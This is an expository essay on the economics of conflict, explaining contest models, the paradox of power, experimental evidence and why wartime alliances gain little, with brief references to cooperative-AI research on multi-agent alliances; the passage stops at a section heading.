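# Dividing Spoils and Creating Surplus: Two Kinds of Cooperation in Conflict Economics and Among AI Developers and Agents

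## What it means to divide a surplus or to create one

People can cooperate to take something from others and share it out, or to make something that did not exist before. Two armies that join to conquer a province are doing the first, and two farmers who join to dig an irrigation canal are doing the second. Both pairs have to agree on a plan, rely on each other to carry it out and settle who gets what, and both may well come out richer. But the armies gain at the expense of whoever already held the province and lived off its harvest, and anything destroyed in the fighting is lost to everyone. The canal brings water to dry fields, so there is more grain that year than there would have been.

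Economists who study war, theft, lobbying and litigation have developed a body of theory about the difference between dividing a surplus and creating one. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies compete and sometimes make agreements, and software agents have begun to do the same. Economist Jack Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* describes two ways of making a living. People can produce and exchange, which enlarges a society's total wealth, or they can engage in predation and conflict, which only redistribute that wealth, less whatever the contenders use up in the struggle. Conflict need not be violent. It includes tripping an opponent to win a race instead of running faster, and Hirshleifer also counts strikes, lawsuits and office backbiting.

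*Surplus* is the total gain to the parties and everyone else affected, compared with what they would have had without the interaction. *Spoils* are a surplus that already exists, which winners take from a loser and then share. An *alliance* is a group that pools effort against an outside rival and must then divide what it wins. An *outsider* is anyone who is affected by a group's cooperation but is not a member of the group. The people of the province are outsiders to the armies' pact, and a farmer living downstream is an outsider to the canal.

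### Why a gain for the members proves little

Game theorists call a game *constant-sum* if the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever they do, and *zero-sum* if that total is zero. Two players in such a game have nothing to cooperate about, since any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, but with three players, two can cooperate against the third. Colman's *Multi-person cooperative games* notes that the sociologist Georg Simmel was apparently the first to point out that a majority can outvote someone in a group of three but not in a group of two. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) extends the point to games in general, arguing that adding a third player to a conflict will usually give some pair a reason to cooperate, "if only against the third player".

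*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game called Matching to study whether learning programs can form alliances. Three players each pick one of two actions and divide one unit of payoff. If all three pick the same action, each gets 1/3. If one player picks differently from the other two, that player gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each.

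Now suppose one of the three players is stubborn and always picks the same action. The other two can match the stubborn player and get 1/3 each, or they can agree to switch together and get 1/2 each. Switching takes some trust, because a player who switches alone becomes the odd one out and gets nothing. If both switch, each gains 1/6 and the stubborn player loses 1/3, so the total is still one unit.

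Hughes and colleagues note that every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but that a subgroup can still make all its members better off. So an agreement can be voluntary, faithfully kept and profitable for everyone who signed it, and still create no surplus. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well among others, from that of a social planner, who cares about the welfare of the whole population. Judging whether an agreement created value requires the planner's perspective. They also warn that people can use skill at cooperation to exclude others, as the allies in Matching do.

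### Counting everyone

To find out what an agreement does, one first has to say what would have happened without it. That is the baseline. Then one lists everyone affected, outsiders included, and adds up how much better or worse off each of them is than in the baseline. Finally one splits the result into three effects:

- a *transfer*, where one party's gain is another's loss and the sum is zero;
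- *waste avoided*, meaning resources that the parties would otherwise have spent on fighting or guarding, or would have destroyed (an agreement that leads to more fighting has a negative entry here);
- *new output*, meaning goods, services or knowledge that would not otherwise have existed.

Theft shows most clearly which costs count as waste. *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency* (Usher, 1987) divides the social cost of theft into four parts: the work the thief could have done instead, the work the victim puts into defence, the goods destroyed in the theft, and deadweight loss. Deadweight loss is the value of production and trade that never takes place, as when a farmer plants less because raiders will take the crop. It belongs under new output as a negative amount, and the other three costs are waste. Usher leaves out the stolen goods because they are a transfer.

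Here is the armies' pact with invented numbers, in units of grain. A and B attack a province worth 60 to its holder, C. The baseline is a peace in which nobody arms.

| Effect | A | B | C (outsider) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The province changes hands | +30 | +30 | −60 | 0 |
| Spending on arms | −8 | −8 | −6 | −22 |
| Grain burnt in the fighting | −5 | −5 | 0 | −10 |
| Net result | +17 | +17 | −66 | −32 |

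A and B together are 34 units better off, but the three parties together have lost 32, all of it waste. If C had handed over the province on hearing of the pact, before anyone had spent anything on arms, only the top row would apply. A and B would gain 60 units, and the total would not change. Neither case creates any new output.

The canal, by contrast, can create a surplus, but whether it does depends on how much others lose. Suppose each of the two farmers puts in work worth 10 and harvests an extra 25, so together they gain 30. If the water comes from a spring that nobody else uses, the whole 30 is surplus. If the canal takes water from a farmer downstream whose harvest falls by 12, then 12 of the pair's gain is a transfer and 18 is surplus. If the downstream harvest falls by 40, the valley is 10 poorer, even though the pair still gain 30.

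Adding up payoffs has limits. It requires measuring the parties' gains and losses in a common unit, and it counts a sack of grain as worth the same to a lord as to a hungry household. Robbery and the return of stolen land also have the same total, since both are transfers that sum to zero. Someone may have excellent reasons to want a transfer, but can't justify it by claiming that it made the parties richer as a group.

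### Why real cases are mixed

Pure division is probably rare. Dafoe and colleagues looked at a standard catalogue of 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two actions, and found some common interest in the overwhelming majority. This count doesn't measure how often each kind of game occurs in real life, but they believe that purely opposed interests are uncommon there too.

Effort that people direct against each other can also benefit bystanders. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) defines conflict as an interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs and combine them against one another. The efforts of two people digging a canal add up, whereas those of two armies fighting each other largely cancel out. The paper reserves the term *pure conflict* for conflicts that bring no benefit to third parties. A promotion contest inside a firm is therefore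 conflict but not pure conflict, because the rivals' extra work may raise the firm's output even though only one of them gets the job. A football match is similar, because the crowd enjoys watching the teams compete.

Litigation and lobbying are harder to classify. Opposing arguments can help a judge or a politician find the truth, which benefits everybody. But they can also spread ignorance, as Skaperdas and Vaidya note of the misinformation that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries paid for. Skaperdas and Vaidya therefore say little about whether non-violent conflict is good or bad on balance. That restraint seems right, because two parties spending against each other can either increase or reduce the total surplus.

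Some historical cases show all three effects together. *Entrepreneurship* (Baumol, 1990) describes the Cistercians, a medieval monastic order that built and improved water mills on a large scale. The mills created new output by grinding more grain with less labour. But once a mill was built, the monks were also known to go to court to stop their neighbours from using animal-powered mills. This moved business from the neighbours to the abbey and left working equipment idle. Elsewhere, the operators of two dams on the same river sued each other repeatedly from the later thirteenth century to the start of the fifteenth, until the upstream side could no longer pay the court fees. Most of their spending on these suits was waste.

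A transfer can raise output by accident. A king's grant of land may go to someone who farms it better than the previous owner, though Baumol sees nothing in the way English monarchs gave out land that would have steered it to better farmers. He also notes that the Italian cities, the Dutch Republic and Great Britain each reached the height of their prosperity after periods of enormously costly fighting, but he doubts that a baron's new way of winning battles contributed to growth the way a new steelmaking process later did. Prosperity after a war does not show that the war produced it, since the same country might have done as well in peace.

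### The choice of baseline

Two neighbouring lords would each harvest 100 units of grain if neither had anything to fear. At war, each spends 20 on soldiers and loses 10 to fire, which leaves 70. Then they agree a truce. The burning stops, but they do not trust each other, so each still spends 15 on soldiers and keeps 85. The truce creates a surplus of 30 for the pair compared with war, but none compared with a secure peace, which would have given them 30 more.

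Both statements are true. The truce avoids waste, and an agreement cannot avoid more waste than the baseline contained, whereas new output is not subject to that limit.

The armies' pact can likewise change from a loss to a gain when the baseline changes. Compared with peace, it loses 32 units. But suppose that without the pact A and B would have raced each other for the province, each spending 15 on arms, with C's defence, C's defeat and the burnt grain unchanged. The race would have wasted 46 units and the joint campaign wastes 32, so the pact saves 14. C is no worse off than he would have been without it, and someone could defend the alliance as a saving.

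Secure peace is the natural ideal, but comparing a real arrangement with it may be unfair, because secure peace may not be available. Skaperdas and Vaidya criticise their own profession for assuming, usually without saying so, that property rights are perfectly self-enforcing at no cost, a condition that the economist Harold Demsetz called "Nirvana". By that standard, almost every real arrangement looks like a failure, including a truce that saves thousands of lives.

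A baseline of open war can be abused in the opposite way. Suppose a gang threatens to burn down a shop, then sells the owner a promise not to. Both sides gain compared with the fire, but compared with a street without the gang, the owner has only transferred money to the gang, and the gang's labor is wasted. The sensible baseline is what would most likely have happened without the agreement. But if one party created the danger that the agreement removes, the agreement should also be compared with secure peace. Otherwise, anyone who first made a threat would count as creating value by agreeing not to carry it out.

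### How economists came to the distinction

The idea is older than the models. Francis Edgeworth, whom Skaperdas and Vaidya quote, wrote in 1881 that when a self-interested agent acts with the consent of the others he affects, we may call it contract in a wide sense, and when he acts without it, war. By that standard, the armies' pact is a contract between the armies and a war on the province. In 1906 Vilfredo Pareto contrasted efforts to produce goods with efforts to appropriate what others had produced. Mainstream economists then mostly studied production and exchange. Hirshleifer complained that the word "war" does not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, the leading textbook of its time.

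Trygve Haavelmo, better known for his work on statistical method, was probably the first economist to formally model the choice between producing and appropriating, in *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution* (1954). According to the University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, a summary of his work, the book set out to explain why some regions are so much richer than others without assuming that their people behave differently. The summary also says that the book anticipated later research on rent-seeking (spending resources to capture income instead of creating it) and on strategic behaviour between countries. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, judge that this part of his work had no discernible impact. Hirshleifer's own list of forerunners supports their judgement. It includes two early articles, by Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer (1974) and by Göran Skogh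 and Charles Stuart (1982), but omits Haavelmo.

Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led the revival in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Stergios Skaperdas soon became one of the main contributors. In *The analytics of continuing conflict* (1988), Hirshleifer treated appropriation as an ordinary economic activity. Rational people, groups or nations divide their effort between producing and seizing (or defending against seizure) according to the marginal return to each. These economists added to Pareto a way to calculate the split, using formulas that convert each side's spending on arms into its chance of winning.

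In a 1990 article, Baumol applied the distinction to entrepreneurs, whom he defined as people who are ingenious at adding to their own wealth, power and prestige, whether or not they do anything useful. He argued that the supply of such people varies between societies, but that their contribution to production varies much more, because rewards draw them to productive work in some societies and to unproductive or destructive work in others. In ancient Rome, a man of rank could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or office, while commerce lowered his prestige and was left largely to former slaves. Cicero, who had a reputation as an honest governor, came home from his province with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times the yearly income he had once said was enough for a life of luxury.

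Baumol did not regard such history as proof, and he relied entirely on other scholars' accounts of it. He concluded that a government can do more by changing the relative rewards for making and taking than by trying to increase the number of enterprising people.

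## What fighting over output costs

How much two neighbouring lords will spend on soldiers depends on what an extra soldier gets them. If one more soldier barely changes the odds of winning, both will keep most of their people in the fields, but if a small lead in soldiers decides who wins, both will arm heavily. Economists can use a formula for how arming changes the odds to work out how much each side would arm.

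*Arming* here means any spending meant to take or defend a share of output rather than add to it, so it covers lawyers and lobbyists as well as soldiers. In a *contest*, each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize, or its share of the prize, and no side gets back what it spends.

### From arming to winning

The formula is the *contest success function*. Write G₁ and G₂ (for "guns") for the arming of the two sides. In the most common version, side 1 wins with probability

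p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

and side 2 wins otherwise. The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of the contest: the higher it is, the more a small lead in arming pays. When m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arming, so a side that arms twice as heavily as its rival wins two times out of three. When m is 0.25, the same lead gives it only a 54% chance. When m is 5, it wins 97% of the time.

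A low m means that luck plays a large part. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a derivation by the economist Jia in which a random shock multiplies each side's arming and the side with the larger product wins. Less random noise means a higher m. In *Anarchy* (2005), Skaperdas suggests that the Thirty Years' War, with its large armies and artillery, had a higher m than the fighting between feudal levies in medieval Europe.

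The odds in this formula depend only on the ratio of the two sides' arming, so 10 soldiers against 5 have the same odds as 1,000 against 500. The result can be read as a side's chance of taking everything or as the share it receives. A 60% chance of taking everything and a certain 60% share are worth the same to someone who is *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about the average outcome. The calculations below assume that both sides are risk-neutral.

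### A fixed prize

Suppose two rivals want a prize worth 100, such as a mine or a government licence, and m is 1. With secure property and an equal split, each would get 50 and spend nothing on arms. If no one enforces the split, it doesn't last, because either rival could win the whole prize by arming even slightly while the other stayed unarmed.

A pact to arm only a little fares no better. If each side spends 1, each expects 50 − 1 = 49. But if one side spends 1, the other does best by spending 9, which gives it a 90% chance of winning and an expected 90 − 9 = 81. The rival's best response to 9 is 21, the best response to 21 is almost 25, and the best response to 25 is 25. The escalation stops when both spend 25, because neither side can then gain by changing its own spending alone. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*.

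The same result follows from comparing what one more unit of arming brings in with what it costs. When both sides arm at the same level G, an extra unit raises a side's chance of winning by m/(4G). For a prize worth Z, that is worth mZ/(4G), and the unit costs 1. Each side keeps adding arms until the two are equal, which gives

G = mZ/4

With Z = 100 and m = 1, each side spends 25 and expects 50 − 25 = 25. Together they use up half of the prize, and their odds are still even, as they would be if neither had armed. Spending rises in proportion to the prize, so a bigger prize means a bigger total loss, although each side also expects to gain more.

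Extra contenders add to the waste. With m at 1, ten rivals for the prize of 100 would each spend 9, or 90 in all, and each would expect a net gain of 1. Rivals spend less in a lopsided contest than in an even one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a version of the formula that favours a defender, who might win 75% of the time against an equally armed attacker. With that advantage, each side in a two-sided contest spends 18.75 instead of 25, because extra arms do less to change the result.

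### Guns and butter

In the fixed-prize model, the prize already exists when the rivals begin to compete. But someone has to produce most of what people fight over, and production and fighting draw on the same people. Hirshleifer's guns-and-butter model includes both production and fighting.

Each of two lords has a resource R, say 100 units of labour, and divides it between arming and growing grain. One unit of labour grows one unit of grain. Both harvests are open to seizure, so the lords are in effect fighting over the total, 2R − G₁ − G₂, and each expects to get that total multiplied by his chance of winning. (If the formula stands for shares, each lord keeps part of his own harvest and carries off part of his neighbour's.)

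When a lord moves one worker from the field to the garrison, the total harvest falls by one unit. But he would have enjoyed only half of that unit on average, so his neighbour bears the other half of the loss. What he gains is a better chance of taking everything. Setting the gain equal to his part of the loss gives, for two equal lords,

arming = mR/(m + 1), and payoff = R/(m + 1)

With R = 100 and m = 1, each lord puts 50 units of labour into arms. The harvest is 100 instead of 200, and each expects 50, half of what he would have if his property were secure. With m = 0.25, each puts only 20 units into arms and expects 80.

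| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with twice the rival's arming | Prize of 100: each spends / expects | Guns and butter, R = 100: each arms / expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% | 6.25 / 43.75 | 20 / 80 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 / 37.5 | 33 / 67 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 / 25 | 50 / 50 |

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, point to another difference between the two kinds of model. A firm that doesn't like its odds in a lobbying contest can stay out and keep its money, but a lord who refuses to arm puts his own harvest at risk.

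A truce between the lords may not reduce their spending on soldiers. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if both lords arm first and then divide the harvest in proportion to their strength, they arm exactly as much as they would for a war.

### The poorer side catches up

If one lord has 120 units of labour and the other has 80, with m still at 1, both lords in this model put 50 units into arming, because each lord's arming depends on the average of their resources. The richer lord has 70 units left for farming and the poorer has 30, which makes a harvest of 100. Since they are equally armed, each expects half the harvest, or 50. Under secure property they would have had 120 and 80, so insecurity leaves the richer lord 70 units worse off and the poorer lord 30.

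Hirshleifer called this the *paradox of power*. Both lords fight over the same total harvest, and each gives up the same amount of grain per soldier, so they choose armies of the same size. These armies take 63% of the poorer lord's labour and 42% of the richer lord's. In *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) write that the poorer contender is rationally motivated to fight harder, and they think this helps explain why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

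The two sides can end up equal only if the poorer side's resource is more than m/(m + 2) of the richer side's, which is a third when m is 1 and two thirds when m is 4. Below that level, the poorer side runs out of people to arm. Durham and colleagues likewise conclude that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

Suppose the lords have 160 and 40 units, with m at 1. The poorer lord puts all 40 into arms and grows nothing. The richer lord puts about 49 into arms and grows about 111 units of grain, of which he expects to keep 61 and the poorer lord expects to get 49. The richer lord's advantage shrinks from four to one in resources to about five to four in expected grain. The poorer lord does better than he would under secure property, which would give him only 40. Security would raise the total harvest from 111 to 200, but the poorer lord has no material reason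 to want it unless someone compensates him. A large total gain from secure property therefore doesn't show that everyone would agree to it.

This may apply only partly to real rivals. Garfinkel and Skaperdas attribute the irrelevance of initial wealth to the assumptions that neither side minds risk and that the two sides' inputs or goods do not complement each other. If either assumption fails, the richer side has the better chance of winning. A poor party plausibly still has an incentive to put a larger share of its resources into fighting, but exact equality between the sides is a product of the simple model.

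### The more productive side loses power

When two sides differ in productivity, the less productive one gives up less to fight. Suppose both lords again have 100 units of labour, but the first lord's land now yields two units of grain for each unit of labour. He gives up two units of grain for each soldier he fields, while his neighbour gives up only one. Economists would say the neighbour has a comparative advantage in fighting.

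Writing β₁ and β₂ for the two sides' productivity, the first lord's chance of winning is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + (β₁/β₂)^(m/(m + 1)))

If he is twice as productive and m is 1, this comes to 1/(1 + √2), or 41%. He puts about 44 units of labour into arms and his neighbour about 62. Together they harvest 150 units, half of the 300 they could have grown if their property were secure. The productive lord expects to get 62 of those units and his neighbour 88, whereas with secure property they would have had 200 and 100.

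This weakens the incentive to improve anything. If both lords start with equally good land, each expects an income of 50. If one doubles the yield of his land, his expected income rises by 12 and his neighbour's by 38. He still gains, so in this version he would make the improvement if it cost him little. But Skaperdas cites work by Gonzalez (2003) in which, under a range of conditions, the improver ends up with less than before. A rational ruler in that position would turn down a better technology even if it were free.

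Garfinkel and Skaperdas think the link between low productivity and power helps explain why, for much of history, the people who lived best were kings, lords, knights and others who specialised in violence or controlled those who did. Skaperdas gives the example of Central Asia, whose tribal federations repeatedly conquered richer and more settled neighbours. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, since one could also list productive states that conquered poorer ones. Skaperdas warns against taking the result literally, because under other assumptions about production the less productive country need not be the stronger one. He expects a weaker claim to hold more generally, that when a country becomes more productive, its chance of winning tends to fall.

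### People playing the games

Laboratory experiments can show whether people behave like the lords in these models. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 subjects. The subjects played in pairs, and each divided an endowment between production and appropriation. The pair's production determined their total income, which they shared according to what each had spent on appropriation.

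Subjects produced less when the experimenters made appropriation more effective. Under some versions of the conflict formula, partners' incomes also differed less than their endowments, as the paradox of power implies. In their review of these experiments, Lacomba and colleagues see broad support for the direction of the model's predictions. They also note that pairs who met repeatedly seldom reached lasting peace.

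In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) used groups of ten instead of pairs. In each of 30 rounds, every subject chose to be a producer or a predator, though the instructions called these roles Type B and Type A. Producers also decided how much of their time to spend on defence. Predators got their income from whatever the producers failed to protect.

If all ten produced and spent no time on defence, each would earn $6.00 a round. But a single predator among nine defenceless producers would earn $54, so this would not be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, seven predators would earn $0.60 each, and three producers, spending 70% of their time on defence, would earn $0.41 each. The group would earn about $5.40 a round out of a possible $60.

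The subjects came fairly close to this. In the last ten rounds, three sessions averaged 7.5 predators, and producers spent 56% of their time on defence. One of the sessions went worse than the theory predicted. Its producers spent only 29% of their time on defence in the last ten rounds, which made predation still more attractive. In two of its rounds, all ten subjects chose to be predators, so there was nothing to take and nobody earned anything.

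Duffy and Kim then ran three sessions with an eleventh subject, who represented a government and set one level of defence for all producers before the others chose their roles. This subject earned the same as a producer. When producers spend 70% of their time on defence, a lone predator earns more than a producer ($2.26 against $1.80). At 80%, the predator earns less ($0.93 against $1.20). The subjects in charge worked this out after about ten rounds on average. In the last ten rounds, they set defence at 79% on average, and there was typically less than one predator in the group.

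All three also tried lowering defence to 70%, hoping that the others would keep producing and that the group could gradually give up defence. Each time, between four and eight players turned to predation. So the group had almost eliminated theft, but each player earned $1.20, compared with the $6.00 they would have earned if no defence had been needed. Most of that loss came from defence.

Duffy and Kim deliberately made predation very effective, so the size of these losses is not an estimate for any real society. They also gave the person in charge the same interests as the producers. The experiment shows that a single binding decision about defence can help a group, but it doesn't test how a ruler who could profit from taxing the group would behave.

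Lacomba and colleagues gave pairs of subjects a completely peaceful option, which the earlier experiments on the paradox of power lacked. If neither player spent anything on conflict, both kept their whole endowment. Otherwise a lottery with m = 1 chose a winner, who then decided how much of the loser's income to take. In theory, players who cared only about their own money would spend half of their endowment on conflict, even when they faced the same partner for ten rounds.

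Conflict spending was considerably lower when the same two people kept meeting, because some pairs stopped fighting, often after a lot of early conflict. To reach peace, players had to risk leaving themselves open to attack and choose not to take a defeated partner's income. In other versions of the game, the loser could destroy their own income to keep it from the winner. This could reduce conflict spending even between strangers, presumably because winning was worth less.

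People in contests often spend more than the theory predicts. Lacomba and colleagues report that in experiments on the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides spread their forces over several battlefields, subjects reacted to changes in the game much as expected but tended to spend too much in total. Overspending is also well known in contests for a fixed prize, and *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* tests theories of why it happens. If people also overspend outside the laboratory, the fixed-prize model's estimate that half the prize is lost is too low. But Duffy and Kim's producers spent too little on defence, so overspending does not occur in every conflict.

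Letting people organise themselves doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) reports an experiment in which subjects could use their resources to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Subjects who could also form groups and pool their resources cooperated no more than those who had to act alone.

### Is the formula right?

All of the figures above depend on the contest success function, and economists adopted this version largely because it is easy to work with. It has some theoretical support, since Skaperdas derived it from a short list of plausible assumptions, including that the outcome between two parties depends only on their own arms and not on those of bystanders. But in 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote that they knew of no empirical estimates of such formulas, although economists had long estimated the corresponding ones for production.

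Experiments test how people respond to the formula, but they can't show whether battles or lawsuits follow it, because the experimenter writes it into the rules. Lacomba and colleagues mention that in studies of real conflicts, it is hard to gather data, decide which non-monetary costs to count and separate one cause from another.

The conclusion that rivals will always arm when nobody enforces property rights depends partly on the formula used for the chance of winning. In an alternative that Hirshleifer examined, that chance depends on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of the ratio, so an unarmed side still has some chance against a lightly armed one. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the first unit of arms adds half a percentage point to a side's chance of winning. That unit brings in 0.5 and costs 1, so neither side buys it, and both can stay unarmed without any agreement.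 This could not happen with the ratio formula, because the first unit of arms against an unarmed rival wins the whole prize.

Economists use the difference version less, again partly for convenience. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that it often produces no stable pair of spending levels in models such as the fixed-prize one.

The reasoning about incentives is more reliable than the numbers. Whenever a side can improve its chances by arming and its rival bears part of the loss, it will arm more than the two would choose together, and more still when a small lead counts for more. The size of the loss depends on how much a small lead counts, which the guns-and-butter model represents as m. Rivals in the model put a fifth of their resources into arms when m is 0.25 and half when m is 1, so nobody can use it to estimate the loss from a particular conflict without first estimating m.

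## Why wartime allies gain little and then fight over the winnings

When three rivals fight over a prize and two of them join forces, the standard contest model predicts that two equal allies may do no better than if each had fought alone, and can easily do worse. This is true even though they can combine their soldiers and don't have to fight each other until the war is over. Economists call this the *alliance formation puzzle*. It is a puzzle because countries, parties and firms form alliances all the time.

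During a war, each ally would rather *free-ride*, letting the other do the fighting, because both benefit from victory no matter who fought for it. After the war, the allies have to divide the prize, and they may fight over it. An ally who expects that fight values victory less and so puts less effort into defeating the enemy.

### Three rivals and a prize of 90

Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and want a prize worth 90. The decisiveness m is 1, so each side's chance of winning equals its share of total arms. If A and B ally, their arms add up. The experiment in *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) is based on a model of this kind.

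If all three fight alone for the prize of 90, each spends 20 on arms, the point at which one more unit brings in only what it costs. Each wins one time in three, which is worth 30 on average, and nets 10 after paying for arms. Together they spend 60.

Suppose A and B ally and firmly agree to split the prize equally. Victory is still worth 90 to C but only 45 to each ally, because half of what A's extra soldiers win goes to B, and the reverse. The allies therefore spend only 10 between them, while C still spends 20, so the alliance wins one time in three. If the allies split their cost equally, each expects 15 from the prize, spends 5 and nets 10, the same as before the alliance. C wins two times in three and nets 40.

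The model determines the allies' total spending, which is 10, but not how they split it. If A pays all 10, A nets 5 and B nets 15, and neither can gain by changing his own spending. So allies who agree on how to divide the prize can still quarrel over who should pay for winning it.

Finally, suppose nobody can enforce the split. If the alliance wins, A and B fight over the prize under the same rules. Each then spends 22.5 for an even chance of getting 90, so beating C is worth only 22.5 to each of them. Together they spend only 3.6 fighting C, who spends 14.4, and they win one time in five. On average, each ally nets 2.7 and C nets 57.6.

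| | Chance that A or B wins | Each of A and B nets | C nets | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fight alone | 2/3 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| A and B ally and split equally | 1/3 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| A and B ally, then fight over the prize | 1/5 | 2.7 | 57.6 | 27 |

The alliance saves resources, but the saving goes to its enemy, C. If the allies split the prize equally, the three players waste 30 less in total than if each had fought alone, and C gains all 30. If the allies expect to fight each other over the prize, waste falls a little further, but only because they rarely win. When they do win, the fight against C and the fight between the allies together use up 63 of the 90 the prize is worth.

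Allies would gain little even without free-riding. If A and B could arm as a single player and still split the prize, each side would spend 22.5 and win half the time. Each ally would net 11.25, barely more than the 10 he could get alone. Joining forces lowers their combined chance of winning from two in three to one in two, so they gain only because they spend less. C would net 22.5, and the total waste would be 45.

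Fighting alone and allying with an equal split yield exactly the same net gain only when m is 1. If m is 0.5, so that luck matters more, each player nets 20 alone but only about 16 as an ally. If m is 1.5, each nets nothing alone and about 5 as an ally. A very decisive contest can therefore make an alliance worthwhile despite free-riding, if the allies can trust each other to share.

### Brothers in arms

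In the published version of the experiment, Ke and colleagues found that former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did. The players also anticipated this, and put less into the joint fight than allies who knew they would share the prize peacefully. *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), a summary from the researchers' own institution, the Max Planck Society, reports that even allies with a guaranteed equal split together spent only half as much as their lone opponent, the same ratio as in the example above.

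Some caution is warranted about these results because an earlier version of the paper, *Brothers in Arms* (2010), reached different conclusions. For that version, Ke and colleagues had 240 students in Munich each play 12 rounds, always in the same role but with changing partners. The prize was 450 tokens (10 euros) in most sessions and 900 in the rest. Allies who won split the prize equally in some sessions and competed for it in a second contest in others. A separate group of 24 students played only the two-person contest, with no shared history.

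The allies in this version did little free-riding. In the later rounds with an equal split, each ally spent about 16% of the prize and the lone player spent about 31%, so the two sides had roughly even chances. Expecting an internal fight did not significantly change what the allies spent. Former allies then used up 69% of the prize fighting each other, which was not significantly different from the 75% used up by strangers. In theory, both should have used up 50%.

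The paper already had the later findings when Konrad and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2012. It is therefore uncertain whether former allies fight harder than strangers, and if so, by how much. But neither version found that fighting side by side made people significantly less aggressive afterwards. In the 2010 version, 37.5% of former allies said they had tried to keep spending low for both players' sake, compared with 16.7% of strangers, but this didn't show in the averages.

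### Shares and promises

The players in those sessions could not choose whether to fight over the prize. *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) reports a follow-up experiment in which players had that choice. The 282 students played 24 rounds each, again for 450 tokens. When an alliance won, each member chose between splitting the prize and fighting for all of it. If only one of them wanted to fight, there was a 90% chance that both had to.

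Players who care only about money should never choose to fight. An equal split gives each player 225 tokens, while a fight is worth 112.5 on average if both spend what the theory predicts. Even so, 24.0% of the victorious alliances ended in a fight. The fighters spent more than predicted, an average of 165 tokens each, so a typical fight was worth only about 60 tokens to each player.

Unequal shares made this much worse. In one set of sessions, a peaceful division gave 70% of the prize to one ally and 30% to the other, and a random draw after the victory decided who got which. In these sessions, 54.5% of the winning alliances fought. Although the smaller share was worth 135 tokens, more than a player could expect from fighting, players offered it were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose to fight than players offered half. Those offered 70% were 11 points less likely. The allies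 seem to have expected these fights, because each spent about 17 tokens less against the common enemy than allies with equal shares did.

Promises of peace had no measurable effect on how often allies fought each other. In two other sets of sessions, each ally stated before the war whether he intended to split or fight, and could change his mind later. The share of winning alliances that fought was 25.4% when partners could see these statements and 27.5% when they could not, close to the 24.0% without any statements. About 89% of the public statements and 81% of the private ones promised peace. When players contradicted their public statements, they had usually promised to split and then chose to fight.

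Players did respond to open hostility, putting about 31 fewer tokens into the war against the enemy when their partner had announced a fight. Someone who plans to turn on an ally therefore has a good reason to hide this, which makes promises of peace less informative.

Fights were also more likely when the allies had contributed unequally, and larger gaps went with fiercer fights. The more a player had spent against the enemy compared with his partner, the more likely he was to reject the split. Ke and colleagues suggest that the bigger contributor may feel entitled to more, want to punish his partner or hope to recover what he has spent. But the players chose their own contributions, so some of this may just be because people who spend heavily in one fight are also keener to fight again. The effect of unequal shares doesn't have this problem, because the experimenters set the shares.

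The published version, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), reports the same findings. The experiment was a hard test for promises because the players were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. A government that breaks its word, by contrast, may find it harder to get allies next time.

### When allies are stronger together

Economists have proposed several answers to the puzzle. Skaperdas argued in 1998 that an alliance can benefit its members if their combined effort is worth more than their separate efforts added together. For instance, one ally may have ships and the other infantry, and neither force is much use alone.

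Suppose that in the worked example the allies' pooled arms count for one and a half times their sum. With a secure equal split, each ally then nets 13.8 instead of 10, and if the arms count double, each nets 16.9. Any bonus from pooling therefore makes the alliance worthwhile when the split is secure. But if the allies expect to fight over the prize, each nets only 5 even when their pooled arms count double. The arms would have to count for more than five times their sum before each ally did as well as it would fighting alone. So complementary strengths can explain alliances that have settled how to share the prize, but they can hardly explain those that have not.

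Konrad and Dan Kovenock proposed in 2009 that limited budgets could also make alliances worthwhile. Suppose whoever spends more is certain to win the prize of 90, and A and B have budgets of 30 each while C has 50. If A and B compete separately, C can beat them both by spending slightly more than 30. But if they ally and each spend slightly more than 25, C can't beat them, and with an equal split each nets almost 20.

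The limits also restrain the allies' later fight over the winnings. Each ally has less than 5 left, so even if they spend all of it fighting each other, each still nets 15 on average. The limits are the only proposed answer that deals with both problems.

It works only under certain conditions. If C could spend 70, the allies would lose even if they fought together. The contest also has to be decisive. In the original example with m at 1, if nobody could spend more than 5, A and B would each net 25 with or without an alliance. Each ally also has to trust the other not to save soldiers for the second fight. Finally, victory may loosen the spending limits if revenue from the conquered land can pay for more soldiers.

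### Sharing in proportion to contribution

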